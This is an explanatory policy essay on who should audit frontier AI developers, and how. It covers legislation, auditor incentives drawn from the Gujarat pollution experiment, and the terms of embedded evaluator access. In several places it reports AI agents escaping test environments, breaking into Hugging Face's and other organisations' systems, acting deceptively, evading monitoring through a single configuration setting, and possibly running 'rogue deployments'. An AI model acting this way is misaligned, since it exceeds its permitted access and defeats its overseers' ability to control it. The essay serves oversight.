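Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three federal proposals: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None was law by December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, whereas the June draft had a section on the "federalization" of state laws regulating the development of AI models.

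Trahan's version sets no binding federal safety standards. The less specific the standards, the more an assessment depends on the company's framework and the assessor's view of what is adequate.

The MONITOR Act would fix the FRONTIER Act's timing problem by requiring approval before a developer releases an advanced model. A regulator that can refuse approval can also demand the complete list of tasks, including those the developer dropped. The regulator would still need to validate the developer's tests or have outsiders check its own tests.

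The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. An evaluator who was there while the team designed the water test might hear the argument for dropping the single-flaw tasks and object before anyone ran the test. None of the other American laws or bills would bring outsiders that close to the decision. But the evaluators would be validators only if they had the authority and time to examine test design, and they would be exposed to the political pressure that CAISI has already experienced.

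The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm third parties, and it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

### The White House accord

President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. It sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

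1. Internal controls monitor the model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended), including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams running the controls and from both sets of auditors.

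Developers' own tests belong in the first layer. In the third, the external auditor assesses controls that the company has already designed. A good auditor could decide that a control doesn't work if it relies on a badly chosen set of tasks, but these terms don't require the auditor to check whether the tasks were well chosen.

Desai argues that two companies could meet this commitment with assessments of very different rigour. For example, a firm might help a developer design its safeguards and then assess them, or agree to a scope that leaves out the largest risks. The objection is sound. The second layer at least separates the people who run the controls from those who check them, although they all work for the same company.

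The accord initially had no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the White House published some on December 3, after its AI task force met with the companies. By December 31, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to convene the board committee.

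The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before they have to set the minimum standards the auditors might use. That could help if the auditors get to criticise the draft standards. But the auditors could also end up signing contracts before anyone knows what they will be auditing. There is no deadline for finishing an audit.

The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. He said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But the signatories accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

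They also agreed that companies should stop their models from hacking into systems or using them in unintended ways. Three of the signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, had recently disclosed problems of this kind in testing. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. An external auditor could usefully examine the safety of the test environment as well as the scores.

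### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its safety chapter commits signatories to having qualified, independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to the signatories' own testing.

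This commitment goes further than an audit of the company's framework because outsiders evaluate the model itself, but it has two exceptions. A developer doesn't need external evaluators if it can show that the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through a full assessment. It also doesn't need them if it can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 working days, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

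Both exceptions are understandable. Retesting every minor update would waste scarce expertise, and a developer can't hire evaluators when none are available. But the developer is the first to judge whether the models are similar, and it may base that judgement on its own tests. If the water test had wrongly scored the earlier model at 14%, it could make the successor look equally safe. The shortage of evaluators also makes it easy to qualify for the second exception, particularly for a company that offers low pay or poor access.

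The code separates the developer from at least some of the testing, but it doesn't assign a third party to check the external evaluators' tests. The developer might notice a bug in those tests, but it has little reason to report one that makes its model look safe.

The AI Act also sets up a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, which can send the European Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission can then demand documents and evaluate the model itself, or appoint independent experts, including panel members, to evaluate it. It can require the developer to reduce a serious risk, and it can restrict or withdraw the model. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

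Suppose the developer reported a low score for cyber risk, but an outside group finds that the released model solves most single-flaw tasks. The panel could raise an alert, and the Commission could reopen the question without the developer's agreement. This is the strongest provision for independent validation in any of these laws and proposals. But it depends on someone noticing a problem, because the panel doesn't routinely check every evaluation.

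The panel isn't entirely independent as a validator either. Its duties under the act include helping to develop methods and benchmarks for evaluating models, so its experts could later have to judge results from tests they helped build. The Commission could avoid this by giving the two jobs to different members.

### Support and opposition

Several large developers have supported some form of outside assessment, but they differ on who should require it. *A blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for federal legislation, includes third-party audits. OpenAI argues that choices about frontier AI should go through democratic processes, and that the federal government has resources no company can replicate, such as classified intelligence, secure computing and expertise in weapons and cyber security. The proposal came out in the same week that OpenAI's chief executive,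 Sam Altman, met congressional leaders and Obernolte and Trahan's draft appeared (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

OpenAI gives good reasons for involving the government, but they are weaker reasons for using private auditors, who would have no classified intelligence unless the government shared it. These reasons better support having a public body write and hold the most sensitive tests.

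Most of the leading American developers signed the EU's Code of Practice. Meta refused in July 2025, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the commitment to external evaluators. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the act and demonstrate its compliance in another way.

California's SB 813 attracted little opposition by the end. The Senate approved the final text 37 to 0, after an earlier version had passed one committee 10 to 0 and another 5 to 2. The bill doesn't require any developer to hire an auditor, which probably made it easier to support. The Senate Rules Committee's analysis of the earlier version, *SB 813* (2026), names Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, as the source of the bill.

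Newsom and Pritzker defended their laws partly by pointing to the lack of federal rules. Pritzker said the federal government was "unwilling to step in", while Newsom called for national regulation. Trump has resisted new AI safety rules, so the federal bills would probably need either his agreement or enough votes in Congress to override a veto.

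## Who should choose and pay the auditor?

The White House accord and Illinois' law both leave each company to hire its own external auditor. This auditee-pays arrangement, in which the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, is also the norm in other industries. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that they knew of no audit market that worked differently.

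The arrangement creates a conflict of interest because the auditor wants repeat business, and a company that dislikes its report can hire a different auditor next year. The company can also shop around before the first audit. Suppose the safeguards in the water example are too weak, and any of five qualified firms could audit them. The firms use different methods, and each has an independent 30% chance of passing the model. A developer that picked a firm at random would have a 30% chance of passing, but one that could predict every firm's verdict would have an 83% chance of finding a firm that would pass the model (1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83).

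In practice, a developer can only guess from a firm's past reports and early conversations about scope, so the real figure would be somewhere in between. All five firms could be honest. But strict firms will tend to lose clients, which gives the others a reason to become more lenient.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on this problem comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the more polluting plants there have had to hire an auditor each year to measure their air and water pollution and report to the state regulator. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could lose it for filing false reports, and could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row.

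Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were probably making up their readings.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to the audit rule. They randomly chose about half to enter the new system, and the rest kept hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

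- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and usually a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of such a back-check but not when one would happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

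Near the end of the second year, the same engineers also made surprise visits to some of the plants in the old system, so the researchers could compare the readings from both groups of auditors with independent measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, and most of their readings were just below it. The back-checks found 59% of readings above the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of ordinary audit readings falsely showed compliance. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report compliance, which cut the rate to about 5%.

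The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (the typical spread of a pollutant's readings) lower under the new system than under the old one. Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This fits the behaviour of the regulator, which threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where the excess was less than half the limit. The size of the improvement is uncertain because a few extreme readings contributed much of it. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11.

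#### The same auditors under both systems

The new system paid better and might have attracted more honest firms, but a different mix of auditors can't explain the result. Some firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. Within the same firm, readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. That gap is larger than the 15 points found without comparing each firm with itself.

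Accreditation mostly tries to select good auditors, but in Gujarat the same certified firms reported differently in the same year depending on who chose them, who paid them and whether anyone checked. A stricter comparison, which measured each firm's readings against back-checks at the same plants, found a smaller and less certain effect (p = 0.12).

#### Why nobody can say which part worked

Every plant in the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The researchers argue that the changes depend on one another. Without back-checks, an assigned auditor could still take a bribe or skip the measurements. A reputation for leniency would still bring in clients if auditors weren't randomly assigned. And if the fee didn't cover the work, even a willing auditor couldn't afford to do it properly.

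The evidence on individual parts is weaker. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing.

They also tested whether more government inspections would reduce pollution. Their report to the study's funder, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), gives preliminary results. Doubling inspections from about two to four a year led to more citations but no significant fall in pollution. So other kinds of extra scrutiny might not have had the same effect as the audit reform.

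### When does shading a report pay?

Suppose an auditor gains g by shading a report, has a probability p of being caught, and loses L if caught. Shading pays on average whenever g is greater than p × L. To deter it, the loss therefore has to satisfy:

L > g / p

If an auditor has a 20% chance of being caught, the loss from being caught must be more than five times the gain from leniency to deter it. If a lenient report would win the auditor $400,000 in profit from future work, being caught must cost it more than $2 million. The $400,000 counts towards that $2 million if the auditor would also lose the future work.

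In the Gujarat package, random assignment and the flat fee reduce g, because auditors can no longer win the next contract by writing a lenient report. Back-checks raise p, and accuracy pay raises L. Auditors became more truthful in the first year, before the researchers had announced any penalty, perhaps because g had already fallen. They may also have feared losing their certificates or their place in the scheme.

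This suggests reducing the gain first. Very large penalties are hard to impose on small auditors, which can go bankrupt, and could scare off honest firms that worry about making mistakes.

### Evidence from credit ratings

Companies that issue bonds usually choose and pay the agencies that rate those bonds. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of how this affects ratings. One of them, Griffin and Tang (2011), examined a single agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of debt sold to investors. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades.

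Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. A difference in the agencies' methods alone would not obviously explain this pattern.

Neither study assigned agencies at random, so this evidence is weaker than the Gujarat experiment's. But it comes from large, sophisticated firms in a rich country, which makes it harder to dismiss Gujarat as a special case.

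Reforms to credit ratings have mostly let issuers keep choosing their rating agency. A 2008 deal between New York's attorney general and rating agencies required issuers to pay upfront. This made it harder for issuers to withhold the fee over a bad rating, but they could still pick a friendlier agency next time. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign agencies to some new securities, but the final law only ordered a study of the idea.

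### What carries over to AI

An AI auditor faces the same temptation as an auditor in Gujarat, but its work is harder to check. Engineers can measure a chimney's smoke again and treat the second reading as roughly true. AI evaluators often have no agreed true value to compare their results with.

Even when they agree on what to measure, chance differences can hide some shading. Suppose the water safeguards fail on 6% of requests, and an auditor and a back-checker each test 500 fresh requests. The standard error of the difference between two honest results is:

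√(2 × 0.06 × 0.94 / 500) ≈ 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points

To accuse no more than 5% of honest auditors, the overseer can act only when the auditor's figure is at least 2.5 points below the back-check. An auditor that takes 2 points off its result would then be flagged in only about 38% of back-checks. With a 20% chance of a back-check, the overall chance of detection would be about 7.5%, so the loss from being caught would have to exceed 13 times the gain from understating the result to deter the auditor.

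AI audits are easier to check than pollution audits in one respect. A factory's emissions change from day to day, but a developer can keep an unchanged copy of the tested model, and the auditor can save every answer. A back-checker could rescore those answers and catch invented or miscounted results at fairly low cost.

It is much harder to catch an auditor that chose easy tasks or made little effort to elicit dangerous abilities. If one auditor reports 14% and another 37% because they used different tasks, rescoring won't show which set was better. Paying auditors for agreeing with the back-checker could then lead them to miss the same things it misses. It would be safer to tie pay to things an overseer can verify, such as complete logs and correct scoring, and to have people review the choice of tasks.

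Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year. Perhaps only two or three firms could audit a particular frontier developer, and conflicts of interest might rule out some of those. A lottery between two firms still stops the developer from choosing its auditor, but the developer can prepare for both.

The small number of clients also threatens auditors' independence. Brundage and colleagues note that other industries often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An auditor paid equally by five frontier developers, with no other clients, would get 20% of its fees from each. The paper suggests that frontier AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on other work. Paying auditors from a pool would solve more of the problem, because no single developer could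 cut off the money.

A small number of audits does make it easier to back-check every one. If each audit had a 20% chance of a back-check, an auditor that does three a year would have about an even chance of having none back-checked that year (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). If the overseer back-checked all three, the loss needed to deter shading in the water example would fall from 13 times the gain to about 2.7 times.

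Reassigning auditors every year would waste a lot of effort, since a new auditor may need months to understand an AI developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client is expensive. An AI auditor could serve a fixed term, perhaps three years, that the developer couldn't end early.

Finally, the regulator in Gujarat could shut down the dirtiest plants, so they had good reason to fear a truthful report. Neither California's new audit law nor the White House accord penalises a developer for a bad audit. Better incentives for auditors would still produce more honest reports, but developers might not respond to them as Gujarat's plants did.

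### Other ways to choose and pay

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee that doesn't depend on the findings | Developer | Developer | The auditor still wants the next contract |
| Compulsory rotation | Developer, which must switch every few years | Developer | The developer can shop again at each switch |
| Pooled levy | Whoever runs the pool | All developers, by a formula | An industry-run pool may favour lenient auditors |
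| Assignment by a regulator | Regulator, preferably by lottery | Developers or a pool | Officials may favour or punish particular companies |
| Payment by insurers | Insurer | Insurer, which can pass the cost on in premiums | Insurers care only about losses they cover |
| Philanthropy | Evaluators and donors decide what to fund | Donors | Money is limited, and developers still control access |

A ban on fees tied to findings is the easiest reform, and both California's law and the FRONTIER Act include one. Brundage and colleagues support such a ban but don't think it is enough, because an auditor may still believe that future work or access depends on being lenient.

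Rotation isn't enough either. Gujarat already had a three-year limit when the researchers found that 29% of readings falsely showed compliance. After Enron, Congress considered compulsory rotation for financial auditors but didn't adopt it, although three former heads of the securities regulator testified in favour. Rotation can still help because a new firm may notice what the last one missed, especially if someone other than the developer picks it.

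Developers could each pay into the pool through a levy set as a share of their revenue or computing budget, so that no company could reduce its bill by complaining about a report. An independent body should run the pool, because the developers' trade body might favour lenient auditors. The Gujarat experiment didn't test a levy, because the researchers raised the money for the pool themselves.

Having a regulator assign auditors is the most direct way to stop developers from shopping for a lenient one, but it gives power to officials, and the political pressure on CAISI shows why that is a risk. A public lottery among accredited auditors would limit the officials' discretion, as long as the same officials don't also control accreditation.

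Insurers are good candidates to pay for audits because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues call them "natural principals for auditing services". However, insurers have no financial stake in losses above the policy limit. If a policy covers $500 million and an attack on a water system causes $2 billion in damage, the insurer bears only a quarter of the loss. Insurers have also asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks from some policies, and an insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to pay for an audit of it.

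Brundage and colleagues find little evidence on how well any of these alternatives work and don't recommend a particular one, but they wanted to see progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. The evidence so far best supports an independent pool combined with random assignment and back-checks, because this is closest to the package that worked in Gujarat. It would still need a trial with AI auditors, because their results are much harder to check.

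### How evaluators are funded now

Philanthropy and payments from AI companies fund most of today's evaluators. METR, one of the best known, relies on donations and states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Its supporters include foundations, individuals and UK AISI, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

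That last rule is stricter than an earlier policy. In the forum post *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder said METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI labs if they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. The founder admitted that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and said that fundraising limited recruitment to some degree, especially given the high pay at AI companies.

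METR still receives what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of companies' models. It uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Free use during an evaluation is hard to object to, since charging testers would only reduce testing. Free use for other research is more of a concern, because a company could withdraw it after a critical report and METR would have to find the money elsewhere. Companies could reduce this risk by committing to a fixed allowance that doesn't depend on what METR reports.

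Anthropic has chosen a more conventional arrangement for one of its evaluators. In September it announced that the consulting firm Accenture would embed evaluators inside Anthropic. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although it said that pooled or government funding would be better and that neither exists yet. In its announcement, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that there was "no settled system for funding independent evaluation".

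Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so the two companies have a business relationship beyond the audit. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Evaluation fees are probably a small share of income for a firm as big as Accenture, but they could matter much more to Faculty, the Accenture business leading the work. A limit on revenue from one client should therefore apply to Faculty as well as to the whole firm.

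The October update also announced that METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. METR refuses company money, and in that respect it is more independent than a paid auditor, but Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it still isn't independent enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time.

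Gyges doesn't show that these ties have softened any of METR's findings, and in such a small field it would be hard to find experts who know nobody at the companies. The point about revocable access is stronger, and neither a levy nor a lottery would solve that problem.

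## What access does an outside evaluator need, and on what terms?

An evaluator that refuses a company's money, as METR does, still needs the company's permission to see anything an ordinary customer can't. The EU's code of practice asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the code doesn't specify what this means in practice. Companies and evaluators therefore settle the terms case by case, usually in private. An investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 is a useful exception, because the investigators published the terms of their access along with their findings.

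### The investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then invited three outsiders to examine the agents' behaviour. Two worked for METR, and the third, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, was under contract to METR. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on August 26.

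They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned, and whether they worked together or hid what they were doing. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the benchmark the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour.

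The agreement excluded several questions that the public might care about more. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. OpenAI also published its own report, which drew partly on the investigators' work, but they didn't see it beforehand or check its claims.

METR had recently published a list of what such an investigation needs, summarised in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The table compares that list with what the investigators got.

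| What METR said investigators need | What they got at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| The ability to search the training data | Nothing, since the training was out of scope |
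| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

For the investigators' first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators objected in a draft that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts selected by a much simpler search. They then tried to trace 100 random messages between the agents to their authors, and concluded that the agents in their transcripts had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Other evaluators could test one set of a company's records against another in the same way, although here both sets came from OpenAI.

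Nobody could read all of this in six days, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of the records. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. The investigators warned that it might have misled them. It tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, and one of its summaries failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. They caught no outright lies but weren't confident they would have noticed any. A second model from another developer could have reread a sample. If its weights were public, OpenAI could have run it on its own machines without sending the records to a competitor.

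### Who set the terms?

OpenAI chose the dates, had a broad right to redact, and agreed with the investigators on a set of questions that left out the most awkward ones. The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other information that wasn't already public. Their private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed 30 quotations in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators edited the draft's structure, emphasis and tone in response.

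OpenAI gave reasons for some of these limits. It said the period began on the day a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems and ended on the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. The investigators' own evidence supported the end date, but checking the start date was out of scope. OpenAI has also said that related behaviour began in training in May and that agents kept compromising its own systems after July 13, so its dates fit the attack on Hugging Face better than the whole problem. It said it limited quotations because of intellectual property, and that it had blocked its own researchers from accessing the missing model too.

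The investigators defended the arrangement, saying that OpenAI had been very forthcoming, had supplied more data when they asked, and had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where the report noted it. The extra visits clearly helped, because the investigators learned only on the third that a label they had taken for a phase of a project was an agent's name.

They also wrote in a footnote that METR's work relies on "developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies", and that they didn't want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They said these considerations affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their substantive claims. Earlier work on AI auditing described an incentive to soften findings but didn't document a case. This unusual admission is closer to a documented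 case, and it comes from evaluators who took no fee. They deserve credit for disclosing it, since readers would otherwise not have known.

### The Frontier Risk Report

A few months earlier, METR had negotiated better publication terms with four companies. For its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how they use those models, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). They also answered a detailed questionnaire from METR. In the report, METR documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions. It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people knowing.

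| | Frontier Risk Report | Investigation at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What the companies shared | Internal models, answers to a questionnaire and other non-public information | Transcripts, message records and conversations with researchers |
| What they could redact | METR left out some supporting context without marking each omission | Anything non-public beyond the general scope and terms. The report says whether redactions were important |
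| Could they block publication? | No, METR didn't need their approval | OpenAI could have redacted most of the findings, which comes close to a veto |

The terms for the May report gave METR more control over it, but those for the August report let readers tell more easily where something is missing. Covering several companies at once probably also helps an evaluator, because it would be obvious if one pulled out.

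The May report drew on a March pilot at Anthropic, in which one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the company's system for monitoring its AI agents. The employee found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic hadn't known about, including one where changing a single setting let an agent's activity escape monitoring. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so a tester who could only send prompts to the finished model would have had little chance of finding it.

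### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside an AI company, usually in its offices, with much the same access as staff doing similar work. They can test live systems, question employees and read internal records, then compare the findings. In the water example, the evaluator could find the 1,000 discarded tasks in the team's files, ask why the team dropped them and run the model on them.

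Regulators in other industries have long kept staff on site. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant, and the regulator of national banks has staff at the largest banks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo was seeking this kind of work when it published the paper, but the incident supports its argument. The agents caused the damage during an internal test, so a check just before public release would have come too late.

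#### What companies promised and what they have done

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised an embedded review team desks, company laptops and "ongoing access". Sam Altman then said OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft spoke in favour of the idea, but their companies don't appear to have named any embedded evaluators by early December.

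Besides METR and Accenture, Anthropic is working with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and is in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. The company says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see the unpublished material and report their reasoned conclusions.

OpenAI named four evaluators on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table also draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

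| Evaluator | What it will examine | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), including failures OpenAI's own tests missed | METR sets its priorities within the run and access agreed with OpenAI |
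| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks on site, with findings for the company and the public |
| Goodfire | The model's internal activity during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some made public |

Transluce's project comes closest to independent validation, because it examines the developer's tests as well as its models. Apollo will check four specific claims, such as that training did not give models an incentive to undermine oversight. This is useful because specific claims can be found false. Goodfire's work is valuable but looks more like technical help for OpenAI than a check on it.

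NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. OpenAI's announcement offers "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and calls the four evaluators good picks. Mowshowitz thinks it plausibly meets OpenAI's commitments under the White House accord but falls short of Altman's pledge, and hopes it will lead to something closer. That seems fair. A six-week project with an agreed scope is much better than a few days of sending prompts, but an employee's access doesn't normally end after six weeks.

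Apollo's agreement with OpenAI sets detailed terms for what Apollo can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

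Suppose an engineer mentions to an evaluator that the team dropped 1,000 tasks from the water test. Under these terms, the evaluator would have to find the tasks in the records or get the company to confirm the claim. This rule is reasonable because it prevents one employee's mistaken remark from becoming a published finding. But it works well only if the evaluator can search the records freely. If access to records is also limited, the company can keep a true claim out of the report by declining to confirm it, and readers will learn only that it declined.

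### Minimum conditions

On September 18 the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on embedded evaluators. Its signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, as well as people from METR, Transluce and other groups that do this work or hope to. Apart from rules on ownership and payment, the letter asks companies to:

- leave editorial control with the evaluators
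- embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them report disagreements with one another and with employees
- let evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, subject only to a time-limited redaction process that protects things like security, privacy and intellectual property
- let them speak directly to the board
- protect them from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding, when their findings are unflattering
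- give them the same access as senior employees who assess similar risks.

The letter calls for standard, enforceable conditions and offers the Forum's earlier standard, AEF-1, as an example. It lists METR's Frontier Risk Report and work by SecureBio and Transluce among the first projects to adopt AEF-1.

Current arrangements meet some of these conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic have both chosen several evaluators, and Apollo's redaction terms are fairly close to the letter's. OpenAI's access terms fall short of the last condition. Accenture may violate the letter's ban on "other significant commercial business" with the company under evaluation, since it is a major customer of Anthropic. On the day the Forum published its letter, Anthropic announced that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. The letter doesn't define "significant",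 but a partnership of that size probably counts as significant.

### Do companies act on outside findings?

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in a company's decisions. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) looked for public evidence that third-party findings influence such decisions. It covered 449 reports on frontier models published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. It identified 1,120 separate findings in these reports and classified 211 of them as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could point to a credible hazard under developers' own safety policies.

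Of the 211 adverse findings, 179 met stricter criteria for significant risk. For these, the study looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company had documented publicly and credited to the finding. It found no such response to 154 of the 179 (86%). Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

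Companies may have acted on some of the warnings in that 86%, since a company can fix a problem quietly or announce a fix without crediting the evaluator. Lawyers may even advise against linking a fix to a warning, because that would amount to admitting that the problem was real. Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious flaws METR found in March, and an evaluator working with a company can see such repairs when the public can't. The 86% is therefore better read as an upper limit on how often companies failed to respond. But outsiders can't check a quiet repair, and companies could easily improve the figure by publishing their responses.

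The paper recommends formal mechanisms for response and follow-up, modelled on those in industries such as food, drugs and finance. The recommendation is sensible, though it is not the work of a separate group: co-author Stephen Casper also co-wrote the earlier *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* and signed the Forum's letter. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and that developers then state which recommendations they will adopt and report their progress. If a senior employee responsible for safety doesn't resolve a serious concern, the evaluator could take it to the board, and in the worst cases to the government.

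### What deeper access costs in independence

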